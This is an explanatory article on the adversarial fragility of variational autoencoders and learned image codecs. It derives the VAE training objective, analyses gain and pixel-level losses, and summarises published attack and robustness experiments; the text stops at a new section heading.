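# Why variational autoencoders and other reconstruction-trained generators are fragile under small input changes

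## Variational autoencoders and attacks on their inputs

An autoencoder is a neural network made up of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short vector of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes and whose decoder can also generate new images. Because the code takes up less space than the image, such a network can be used to compress images. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes how an attacker could exploit this kind of compression scheme.

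In one attack scenario, a sender and a receiver share a trained VAE and exchange pictures as latent codes to save bandwidth. The sender runs the encoder and the receiver runs the decoder. The attacker has a copy of the VAE but no control over the bytes that pass between them. The attacker slightly alters the pixels of a kitten picture and puts it on a web page. The sender sees a kitten and compresses the picture, but the receiver's decoder turns the code into a different picture, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

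Encoding and decoding can also happen at different times. A surveillance system might store compressed video and later analyse what the decoder rebuilds. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) describes a contract that looks harmless to the sender but arrives as a different document. These cases are hypothetical; neither group attacked a compression product in use. In each case, the attacker needs a change to the input that a viewer would overlook but that alters the decoded output in a way that matters. Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker can find such a change.

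### How a VAE represents an image

Kos and colleagues compressed MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, into codes of 50 numbers. An ordinary autoencoder maps each image to a single code and is trained to reduce the distance between the image and its reconstruction.

Kingma and Welling (2013), who introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, start by assuming that images arise in two steps. First, a code $z$ is drawn from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior. This is usually a standard normal distribution, in which every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. Second, an image $x$ is drawn from a distribution $p_\theta(x|z)$, whose parameters the decoder (a network with weights $\theta$) computes from $z$. The decoder outputs one probability per pixel for a black-and-white image, or a mean value for each pixel and channel for a colour image.

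Given an image, one would like to know which codes could have produced it. Bayes' rule gives the answer, the true posterior:

$$p_\theta(z|x) = \frac{p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)}{p_\theta(x)}, \qquad p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

The integral runs over all possible codes, and with a neural network inside it there is no practical way to compute it. The encoder, a second network with weights $\phi$, therefore supplies a substitute, the approximate posterior. In the standard VAE this is a normal distribution with independent coordinates:

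$$q_\phi(z|x) = \mathcal{N}\big(z;\ \mu_\phi(x),\ \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_\phi^2(x))\big).$$

The encoder outputs two vectors for each image, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which define a normal distribution over codes. To reconstruct the image, the model samples a code from this distribution and decodes it. Kingma and Welling write the sample as $z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. All the randomness is in $\epsilon$, outside the network, and the rest of the computation is differentiable. This "reparameterisation trick" lets gradient descent train the encoder and decoder together. It also helps an attacker compute the derivative of the reconstruction with respect to the input pixels, which is as easy as computing it with respect to the weights.

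As a side effect, two passes over the same image give slightly different reconstructions. Experimenters either average over many draws or skip the draw and decode the mean $\mu$, as Kos and colleagues do in their main experiments.

### The training objective

Training a VAE relies on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right].$$

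It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric: swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes its value.

Ideally, training would make the images in the dataset as probable as possible under the model, that is, it would maximise $\log p_\theta(x)$. The intractable integral rules this out. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive the way round it in a few lines. Since $p_\theta(x) = p_\theta(x,z)/p_\theta(z|x)$ for every $z$, one can average the logarithm of the right-hand side over codes drawn from the encoder, multiply and divide by $q_\phi(z|x)$ inside the logarithm, and split the result in two:

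$$\log p_\theta(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{q_\phi(z|x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{ELBO}(x)} + \ \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\big).$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the first cannot exceed $\log p_\theta(x)$, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The gap between the ELBO and $\log p_\theta(x)$ is the encoder's error, measured as the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the true one. When the decoder is fixed, $\log p_\theta(x)$ is constant, so any change to the encoder that raises the ELBO reduces this error by the same amount.

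Writing $p_\theta(x,z)$ as $p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)$ turns the ELBO into the form that programmers use:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term, the reconstruction term, is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, given a code drawn for that image. In the usual VAE, $\log p_\theta(x|z)$ is a sum over pixels, so this term is a pixel-level loss with its sign reversed. The loss is cross-entropy for black-and-white images and squared error (up to scale and a constant) when the decoder assumes Gaussian noise of fixed variance.

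The second term charges the encoder for every departure from the prior. For a normal distribution with independent coordinates it has a closed form,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big).$$

A coordinate with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ adds nothing to the KL term and carries no information about the image. One with $\mu_j = 2$ and $\sigma_j = 0.1$ adds about 3.8. Accurate reconstruction favours narrow, well-separated clouds, one for each image, while the KL term pushes every cloud towards the same broad one around the origin. That pressure keeps the space of codes filled, so that a code drawn from the prior decodes to something plausible.

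Older variational methods fit a separate approximate posterior to every image by running an optimisation loop for each one. In the notation of *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026), they treat the parameters $\lambda^{(i)}$ of the $i$-th posterior as free variables. A VAE instead computes them as $\lambda^{(i)} = f(x^{(i)};\phi)$, with one function and one set of weights for the whole dataset. This is called amortised inference. The encoder learns to infer codes once, during training, and afterwards needs only a single pass for each image. This matters a good deal for robustness because the single pass does not check the resulting code against the decoder.

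### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ that an attacker adds to an input $x$ to spoil the model's output on $x + \delta$. The attack happens after training and does not change the model's weights. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) classes it as an evasion attack, in contrast to a poisoning attack, which corrupts the training itself.

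Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation $\delta$. The L2 norm is its ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. A perturbation budget $c$ is a limit on one of them, such as $\|\delta\|_2 \le c$. Budgets stated in different norms are not directly comparable, because the norms can disagree about which of two perturbations is larger. In an MNIST digit with pixel values between 0 and 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 in both norms, so it is the larger change under L-infinity but the smaller one under L2.

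Some attacks replace the fixed budget with a penalty. The attacker minimises the attack's score plus $C\|\delta\|$, where the constant $C$ sets how heavily distortion is penalised. The optimisation then determines the size of the perturbation. Because that size can vary from image to image, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, use a fixed L2 budget instead to make comparisons more consistent. Attackers usually also keep every pixel within its valid range, from black to white.

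Most attacks on VAEs assume white-box access, where the attacker knows the architecture and the weights. In the compression scenario, the attacker gets both from the shared copy of the model. The attacker runs the altered image through the network, computes a score for how well the attack is working, and uses the derivatives of that score with respect to the pixels to adjust the image slightly. The attacker then repeats the process, often for hundreds of steps.

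A targeted attack aims for a particular output, such as the payment request, while an untargeted attack aims for any wrong or ruined reconstruction. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) calls these "supervised" and "unsupervised" attacks. Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of untargeted damage, a poor version of the right image and an image unlike the right one.

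### What the attacker optimises

Let $g(z)$ be the decoder's image for code $z$, let $z_\delta$ be a code drawn from $q_\phi(z|x+\delta)$, and let $x_t$ be a target image. Attacks on VAEs mostly use one of three objectives.

The most direct course is to match a target output. In the form that Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues use, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|g(z_\delta) - x_t\|_2 + C\|\delta\|.$$

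This is an output attack because it scores the perturbation by the resulting reconstruction. Kos and colleagues use a variant whose target is the model's own reconstruction of $x_t$, which the decoder can produce, and they measure the match with the VAE's training loss.

Alternatively, the attacker can ignore the output and match the target's latent distribution:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le c}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,q_\phi(z|x_t)\big).$$

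Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) proposed this latent attack in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, with a penalty in place of the budget; the version above follows Barrett and colleagues. The decoder receives only the code, so if the altered kitten and the payment request have the same distribution over codes, it will produce the same distribution of outputs for both. The optimisation doesn't need to run the decoder, so each step takes less computation. When the two distributions have equal standard deviations, the KL divergence reduces to $\sum_j (\mu_j - \mu_{t,j})^2 / 2\sigma_j^2$, a squared distance between the means that gives most weight to the coordinates with the smallest standard deviations. Kos and colleagues use the plain L2 distance between code vectors instead.

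The remaining objective has no target. Barrett and colleagues call it the maximum damage attack:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le c}\ \|g(z_\delta) - g(z_0)\|_2,$$

where $z_0$ is a code drawn for the unaltered image. It is also an output attack, and it seeks the perturbation within the budget that moves the reconstruction furthest. Here the budget is indispensable, because nothing else in the objective keeps $\delta$ small.

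### Gain

The maximum damage attack raises a question that calculus can answer for small perturbations: in which direction should the attacker push, and how much will the output move? Fix the noise $\epsilon$, or decode the mean, so that the whole VAE becomes an ordinary function $f$ from images to images. Its Jacobian $J$ at an image $x$ is the table of all its partial derivatives; the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ says how fast output pixel $i$ changes as input pixel $j$ changes. For a small perturbation,

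$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta.$$

The gain of a perturbation is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change, $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 / \|\delta\|_2$. It depends on direction. Take an "image" of two pixels and the Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & 1.4 \\ 1.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Brightening both pixels equally, with a perturbation of length 0.1, moves the output by 0.3, so the matrix has a gain of 3 in that direction. Brightening one pixel and darkening the other by the same amount, again with length 0.1, moves the output by only 0.02, a gain of 0.2. Changing one pixel alone gives a gain of about 2.1, so an attacker who tested the pixels one at a time would miss the worst direction.

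The numbers 3 and 0.2 are the singular values of $J$. A matrix turns the sphere of all perturbations of length 1 into a (possibly flattened) ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes. The largest singular value of $J$ is the highest gain that a very small perturbation can have at that image. The Lipschitz constant limits the gain of perturbations of any size at any input. Barrett and colleagues define it as the smallest $M$ for which $\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2 \le M\|x_1-x_2\|_2$ holds for every pair of inputs.

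In a real VAE the singular values are very unequal because the code is narrow. If 784 pixels pass through 50 numbers, at most 50 singular values can be nonzero, and a small push in any of the other 734 directions has no effect to first order. Suppose, for illustration, that one singular value is 10 and the other 49 are 1. Random noise would then have a typical (root-mean-square) gain of about 0.44, so the model would appear to suppress disturbances in a random-noise test, even though an attacker who found the direction with singular value 10 could amplify a small change tenfold.

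A perfect reconstruction has $f(x) = x$, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix and every perturbation has a gain of exactly 1. A faithful reconstruction should therefore change about as much as its input, rather than have a gain of zero. Barrett and colleagues point out that nearly any change to a VAE's input changes its reconstruction, so the output cannot be required to stay constant within some margin of the input, as a classifier's label can. A model is fragile where the gain is well above 1 or where the reconstruction changes its meaning.

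Either of these two signs of fragility can occur without the other. A gain of 5 on a perturbation of length 0.01 moves the output by only 0.05, which nobody would notice. In the contract example, a reconstruction that alters one digit of the price differs from the original in very few pixels but changes the terms of the contract. A change of meaning is evidence of fragility only if the altered input still looks like the original. An attacker allowed a large enough perturbation could paint the payment request over the kitten, and a decoder that then reconstructed the request would be working correctly.

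## What a pixel-level training loss demands and what it leaves free

A VAE's training loss is the sum of pixel errors and a KL term, which training lowers over a set of images. It has no term for gain (how strongly the model amplifies input changes) or for meaning. One explanation attributes the model's fragility to the pixel errors, and testing it requires the exact form of the loss.

### Squared error and cross-entropy

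Suppose the decoder outputs a mean value $g_i(z)$ for pixel $i$, and the model assumes that the true pixel differs from this mean by Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. The probability density of the pixel is then

$$p(x_i|z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s^2}} \exp\left(-\frac{(x_i - g_i(z))^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The model also assumes that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so the density of the whole image is the product of the pixel densities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss. For an image of $D$ pixels,

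$$-\log p(x|z) = \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{D} (x_i - g_i(z))^2 + \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi s^2).$$

If $s^2$ is fixed, the last term is a constant and only the squared error matters. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (2020) makes the converse point that training with squared error assumes Gaussian noise of constant variance.

For black-and-white images the decoder outputs a probability $y_i$ that pixel $i$ is white. A white pixel ($x_i = 1$) then has probability $y_i$ and a black one ($x_i = 0$) has probability $1-y_i$. The single expression $y_i^{x_i}(1-y_i)^{1-x_i}$ covers both cases, and its negative logarithm, summed over pixels, is the cross-entropy:

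$$-\log p(x|z) = -\sum_{i=1}^{D} \big[x_i \log y_i + (1-x_i)\log(1-y_i)\big].$$

Under cross-entropy, a white pixel adds 0.11 to the loss if the decoder gave it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the decoder gave it 0.01. Cross-entropy therefore penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error, which is at most 1 for a pixel between 0 and 1 (before the weight $1/2s^2$). Both losses are lowest for a given pixel when the output equals the input.

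### The pixel variance as a weight

The factor $1/2s^2$ sets the price of a pixel error relative to the KL term. At $s^2 = 0.5$ a squared error of 1 costs 1. At $s^2 = 0.01$ it costs 50, while the KL term stays as it was. Multiplying the whole loss by $2s^2$ does not move its minimum, and gives

$$\sum_i (x_i - g_i(z))^2 + 2s^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

This has the form of a beta-VAE, a common variant that multiplies the KL term by a chosen number $\beta$. With plain squared error as the reconstruction term, $\beta = 2s^2$. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Beta-Sigma VAE*, prove the slightly more general result that a beta-VAE with fixed pixel variance $C$ has the same gradients, up to a constant factor, as an ordinary VAE with pixel variance $\beta C$. Raising $\beta$ in such a model amounts to assuming noisier pixels, so any robustness result for a beta-VAE of this kind is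 also a result about pixel variance.

Kim and Lee complain that papers often report $\beta$ without $C$, which leaves the actual weighting unknown. They add that models of similar visual quality appear in the literature with log-likelihoods from $-10^6$ to $10^6$. A small programming choice can also greatly change the weighting. If the code averages the squared error over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit instead of summing it, and leaves the KL term unchanged, the effective $\beta$ is 784.

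The equivalence breaks down when the model learns $s^2$ during training, because the term $\frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi s^2)$ is then no longer constant. For a total squared error $S$, the loss is lowest when the variance is $S/D$, the average squared error per pixel. Substituting this into the loss gives $\frac{D}{2}\log S$ plus a constant. Halving the error on a 784-pixel image therefore lowers the loss by about 272, however small the error already is. With $s^2$ fixed at 0.5, reducing the error from 1 to 0.5 lowers the loss by only 0.5. A learned variance thus continues to reward accuracy substantially at small errors, where a fixed variance rewards it little. Kim and Lee note that the learned variance tends towards zero as training goes on.

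### Every pixel counts the same

Because the loss is a plain sum over pixels, it does not depend on where an error falls or what the neighbouring pixels show. Shuffling the pixels of an image and its reconstruction in the same way would leave the loss unchanged.

Brightening every pixel of a 28 by 28 digit by 0.12 gives a squared error of $784 \times 0.12^2$, or about 11.3, although a viewer would still read the same digit. If ten white pixels are enough to close the gap in a 5 and make it a 6, a reconstruction with those ten pixels flipped has a squared error of 10, so the wrong digit scores better than the brightened one. Cross-entropy gives the same ranking. If 650 of the pixels are black, giving each of them a 0.12 probability of being white adds about 83 to the loss, while giving ten white pixels a 0.01 probability of being white adds about 46.

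Researchers in image compression have long known that squared error predicts perceived quality poorly, as *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) reports. One alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the original and reconstructed images, and its multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, does so at several resolutions. Another, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), passes both images through a neural network and compares the internal activations. *Theoretical Insights into the Use of Structural Similarity Index In Generative Models* (2020) suggests replacing squared error with an SSIM distance in the VAE's reconstruction term. An adversarial loss instead uses a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real images from outputs, while the first network learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. Networks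 trained this way are called generative adversarial networks (GANs).

### Averages and blur

Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, given everything the decoder knows. If the decoder answers 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 whichever value turns up. If it commits to 0 or to 1, it has an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-a)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[x]-a\big)^2,$$

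which is smallest when the answer $a$ is the mean. Cross-entropy has its minimum at the same place. The answer 0.5 costs 0.69 on average and the answer 0.99 costs 2.3.

When the code specifies an edge's position only to within a pixel or two, the decoder lowers its loss by drawing a gradual grey transition there, which is one source of the blur VAEs are known for. *Disentangled Inference for GANs with Latently Invertible Autoencoder* (2019) describes blurry output as the usual result of distance-based reconstruction losses and adds a discriminator to counter it.

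The encoder's clouds determine how much the decoder must average. For a fixed encoder and squared error, one can work out the best possible decoder output at each code $z$. It is a weighted mean of the training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$g^*(z) = \frac{\sum_i q_\phi(z|x_i)\, x_i}{\sum_i q_\phi(z|x_i)},$$

in which each image counts in proportion to the density of its cloud at $z$. Where many clouds overlap the output is a blend, and where one cloud dominates it is nearly that single image. Sharp reconstructions therefore require clouds that overlap little.

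Kim and Lee distinguish this kind of blur from blur in newly generated images. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, their model with fixed variance and $\beta = 10$ produced blurry reconstructions. Another model, with learned variance and $\beta = 1$, reconstructed faces fairly clearly but generated unrealistic new ones. Its encoder's distributions had drifted from the prior, so codes drawn from the prior often landed where the decoder had little training.

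### The space around the training images

Training evaluates the loss only at the training images, which can leave the network's sensitivity to small input changes undetermined. Suppose a one-pixel autoencoder is trained on the values 0, 0.5 and 1 and computes $f(x) = x + \sin(2\pi x)$. It reconstructs all three values with zero squared error. Its slope at 0 is $1 + 2\pi$, about 7.3, so changing the input from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by 0.073. The function $f(x) = x$ also has zero training error, but its slope is 1.

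A VAE is somewhat more constrained because it draws its codes at random. When the reconstruction is good and the cloud is narrow, the expected squared error is approximately

$$\|x - g(\mu)\|_2^2 + \sum_j \sigma_j^2 \left\|\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right\|_2^2.$$

The second part penalises a decoder whose output changes quickly within the cloud. Training adds noise to the code, not to the pixels, so no comparable penalty limits how far the mean $\mu$ moves when an input pixel changes, unless the designer adds a term that smooths the encoder.

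An experiment on learned image codecs shows how much freedom the loss leaves in practice. These codecs are autoencoders that round their codes and store them as bits. Their loss combines reconstruction error with the number of bits, which replaces the KL term. *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* (2021) attacked several of these codecs and reported the result as a difference in peak signal-to-noise ratio ($\Delta$PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared error in decibels (dB). $\Delta$PSNR equals $20\log_{10}$ of the gain, so 0 dB means a gain of 1, and every additional 6 dB doubles the gain.

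The study then fine-tuned four codecs on attacked images, using the same form of loss to train each codec to reproduce the perturbed image it received. The average $\Delta$PSNR fell from 17.3 to 11.5 dB for the codec that improved most and from 12.7 to 8.9 dB for the one that improved least, so the gain fell by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.9. After fine-tuning with perturbations of this size, the codecs compressed ordinary images about as efficiently as before. The same type of loss can therefore result in very different gains, depending partly on the training images. Even the lowest of these averages, 8.9 dB, corresponds to a gain of about 2.8.

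### The argument from pixel loss to fragility

So far, this shows only that a pixel-level loss allows high gain. The stronger claim is that the loss also produces it. On this account, pixel error falls whenever the reconstruction gains detail, and when $s^2$ is small, even faint detail lowers the loss considerably. To preserve detail, the encoder must keep the clouds of similar images apart, so it makes them narrow. A small change to the input then moves the mean many cloud-widths, into another image's region, and the decoder's output is visibly damaged.

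The claim that detail requires narrow clouds follows from the loss. Combining the decoder penalty above with the closed form of the KL term, the part that depends on $\sigma_j$ is

$$\frac{\sigma_j^2}{2s^2}\left\|\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{2}\big(\sigma_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_j^2$ to zero gives

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \|\partial g/\partial z_j\|_2^2}.$$

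If a unit step in the code changes the image by a distance of 2, the best standard deviation for the encoder's noise is 0.45 at $s^2 = 1$ and 0.05 at $s^2 = 0.01$, because a smaller $s^2$ penalizes pixel errors more heavily.

### Testing the argument on a linear VAE

The rest of the argument can be checked exactly in a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) that the best such VAE is the same model as probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical method that describes data by the directions in which they vary most. At this optimum the approximate posterior equals the true one, so any fragility would have to come from the loss rather than from encoder error.

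Consider one direction in image space, along which the training data have variance $v$ and mean zero, with $v > s^2$. Write $x$ for an image's position along this direction. The solution that Lucas and colleagues give then reduces to three short formulas. The decoder multiplies the code by $\sqrt{v - s^2}$. The posterior mean is $x\sqrt{v - s^2}/v$. The posterior variance is $s^2/v$. Decoding the posterior mean gives a reconstruction of

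$$\sqrt{v-s^2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{v-s^2}}{v}\,x = \frac{v-s^2}{v}\,x,$$

so the gain is $(v-s^2)/v$, which is always below 1.

The latent side looks very different. A unit change in the input moves the posterior mean by $\sqrt{v-s^2}/v$ and leaves the variance alone. The KL divergence between the old posterior and the new one is the squared shift divided by twice the variance:

$$\frac{(v-s^2)/v^2}{2s^2/v} = \frac{v-s^2}{2vs^2}.$$

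The following table gives the values for $v = 4$ when the input changes by 1.

| Quantity | $s^2 = 1$ | $s^2 = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the posterior mean | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence between the posteriors | 0.375 | 49.9 |
| Change in the image per unit of code | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Gain | 0.75 | 0.9975 |

Lowering the pixel variance multiplies the KL divergence by 133, as predicted, but barely affects how much the reconstruction changes. The code moves about as far as before, but the KL divergence measures that move relative to the spread of the encoder's distribution, which has shrunk. At $s^2 = 0.01$ the mean moves ten standard deviations, but each standard deviation in the code changes the image by only 0.1, so the output changes by about 1.

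The same holds in every direction. If the data's variance in some direction is below $s^2$, the best linear VAE ignores that direction and the gain there is zero. A maximum damage attack with an L2 budget of $c$ therefore always moves the reconstruction by less than $c$, so the attacker has to change the input more than the 
reconstruction changes. The argument thus fails for a linear VAE, but only at its last step.

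### What a nonlinear decoder adds

A flexible decoder can supply what the linear one lacks. Suppose there are only two training images and the code is a single number. The encoder places the clouds at $-1$ and $+1$, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. By the weighted-mean formula, the best decoder blends the two images, giving the second one a weight of

$$w(z) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2z/\sigma^2)}.$$

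The decoder's output changes from 90 per cent of the first image to 90 per cent of the second over 2.2 units of code when $\sigma = 1$, but over only 0.022 units when $\sigma = 0.1$. The narrower clouds make the decoder a hundred times steeper at the midpoint. An input that the encoder places near the midpoint would need only a tiny change to be decoded as the other image.

However, training does little to enforce this cliff. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the midpoint lies ten standard deviations from both means, so the encoder will practically never draw a code there. Another decoder could output each image unchanged within five standard deviations of its mean and blend the two evenly across the gap between. Its slope would be 50 times lower than the cliff's, with almost the same loss. The argument is more plausible when thousands of clouds crowd together near the origin and leave no room for gradual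 blending. Even then, the damage depends on which images are neighbours in the code space, since a quick switch between two similar images of a seven would do little harm.

Barrett and colleagues tested the role of cloud width by training VAEs on MNIST with the encoder's standard deviation fixed in advance and the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder capped. They then estimated how large a perturbation each model could withstand. The caps mattered far more than the standard deviation, which agrees with the linear case, where narrow clouds by themselves do no damage. The experiment leaves open whether narrow clouds lead to steeper decoders in ordinary training, because the caps limited how steep the decoders could become.

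### Experiments that change the loss

A clean test would train one VAE architecture several times, changing only the reconstruction loss from pixel-level to perceptual to adversarial, and then attack each copy with the same perturbation budget. The experiments below instead compare related networks, mostly codecs and super-resolution models (which enlarge small images).

The closest match comes from *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Two of the eight models it tests, ESRGAN and RRDB, have the same architecture, with 16.7 million parameters each. ESRGAN was trained with an adversarial loss and a perceptual loss, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *ESRGAN* to obtain more natural textures, while RRDB was trained without the GAN. Choi and colleagues changed each input pixel by at most 8/255 and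 measured the PSNR between the outputs before and after the attack, where a lower value means more damage. On a set of 100 photographs, the PSNR was 14.59 dB for RRDB and 9.57 dB for ESRGAN, so the typical output change was about 1.8 times as large for ESRGAN. Choi and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to produce sharp textures also turns small perturbations into unwanted textures. The comparison covers only one pair of networks and cannot separate the effect of the perceptual loss from that of the adversarial loss.

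*Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* provides five more pairs. It reports attacks on codecs trained with either squared error or MS-SSIM, using perturbations too faint to notice on 24 test photographs at six quality levels. The table shows the average $\Delta$PSNR, with the corresponding gain in brackets.

| Codec | Trained with squared error | Trained with MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Ballé2016 | 14.0 dB (5.0) | 20.6 dB (10.7) |
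| Ballé2018 | 11.4 dB (3.7) | 16.5 dB (6.6) |
| Minnen | 10.4 dB (3.3) | 15.0 dB (5.6) |
| NLAIC | 10.2 dB (3.2) | 15.0 dB (5.6) |
| Cheng2020 | 18.3 dB (8.2) | 14.0 dB (5.0) |

In four of the five pairs, the codec trained with the pixel-level loss was less fragile. The MS-SSIM codecs used fewer bits per pixel in every pair, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because higher bitrates made codecs more fragile in this study. A more serious reservation is that both the attack and the score use squared error, so they count shifts in pixel values that an MS-SSIM loss may barely penalize.

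The bitrate finding gives the argument from detail some support. The training loss of a high-bitrate codec penalizes pixel errors heavily, much like that of a VAE with a small $s^2$. According to the study, coarse rounding at low bitrates removes the perturbation along with the fine detail, whereas a codec that preserves detail also preserves the perturbation. Similarly, the linear VAE's gain rises from 0.75 towards 1 as $s^2$ falls. But preserving a perturbation cannot take the gain above 1, and these codecs had gains of 3 to 11, so the rest must come from amplification inside the networks.

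There is also a theoretical reason to expect realistic outputs to be fragile. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2023) studies networks that restore an image from a degraded version. The degraded version has lost information, so many originals are consistent with it. A network trained on squared error can output their average, which is blurry but changes slowly as the input changes. A network without randomness whose outputs must look like real images has to produce a single plausible original for each input. To cover the whole range of originals, it must produce very different outputs for nearly identical inputs.

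Their theorem makes this precise. Let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions lie, between pairs of restored and degraded images and pairs of real and degraded images. For outputs that are realistic enough, the Lipschitz constant of the network is at least

$$\frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are positive constants that depend on the problem. As $W$ approaches zero, the Lipschitz constant grows without limit. Their toy problem shows the contrast. A number $X$ and some noise $N$ both have a standard normal distribution, and the network sees only $Y = X + N$. The best answer under squared error is $Y/2$, which has a slope of 0.5 everywhere. Its variance is 0.5, half that of the real $X$. When Ohayon and colleagues trained a network with an adversarial loss instead, its output swung up and down as $Y$ changed, and it swung more the less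 they penalised instability.

They also compared two face restorers on 1,000 degraded portraits, using an attack meant to make a gender classifier label the restored faces as female. For GFPGAN, a model built for realistic output, the share labelled female rose from 63.3 to 72.2 per cent. For an RRDB network they trained on the same data with only a pixel-level loss, it fell from 59.1 to 56.9 per cent. The two models differ in architecture as well as loss. Across fourteen super-resolution methods, the more realistic ones also tended to have higher gain, although the main plots omit methods far from the trend.

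The theorem can apply to an autoencoder's decoder, which has to restore an image from a code that has lost information. If it does, a decoder with sharp, realistic output must be steep, so a small change in the code can cause a large change in the image. How much this helps an attacker depends on how far a small change to the encoder's input can move the code. The theorem does not apply to the autoencoder as a whole, because its input is the complete image, and a network that copied that input would be perfectly realistic with a gain of 1.

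*Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026), a later paper on face restoration, studied the same trade-off by limiting the amplification in a restoration network and measuring how much output quality fell. Realism, scored by the Fréchet inception distance (FID, lower is better), worsened from 37.05 to 40.77, while PSNR on clean inputs fell by only 0.31 dB. Both measures worsened much more in a second version of the method, with FID rising from 40.24 to 57.04 and PSNR falling by 2.32 dB.

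Comparisons between whole codecs are harder to interpret. Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025) tested ten types of codec in *NIC-RobustBench* and found three generative ones among the most vulnerable: HiFiC (which uses a GAN), CDC (a diffusion model) and QRes-VAE (a VAE). They warn that these models are also larger than the others, which might explain their vulnerability. *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* had placed HiFiC in the middle of its range, at 13.5 dB, less fragile than two of the seven codecs trained with squared error. Whether a codec was trained with an adversarial loss is therefore a poor guide to how it will rank.

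Adding other losses to the pixel-level one has not made autoencoders safe. Kos and colleagues successfully attacked a VAE-GAN, which trains a VAE together with a discriminator. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, trained with a pixel-level loss, LPIPS and an adversarial loss, is also vulnerable. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) made this autoencoder more robust while still scoring reconstructions by squared error and LPIPS. They retrained the encoder on inputs perturbed by up to 8/255 per pixel, with the clean image as the target output, and added a loss term that kept the codes of clean images close to their original values. On 5,000 clean test photographs, reconstruction PSNR rose from 23.68 to 24.46 dB.

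## Pixel distance as the attacker's goal and as the measure of damage

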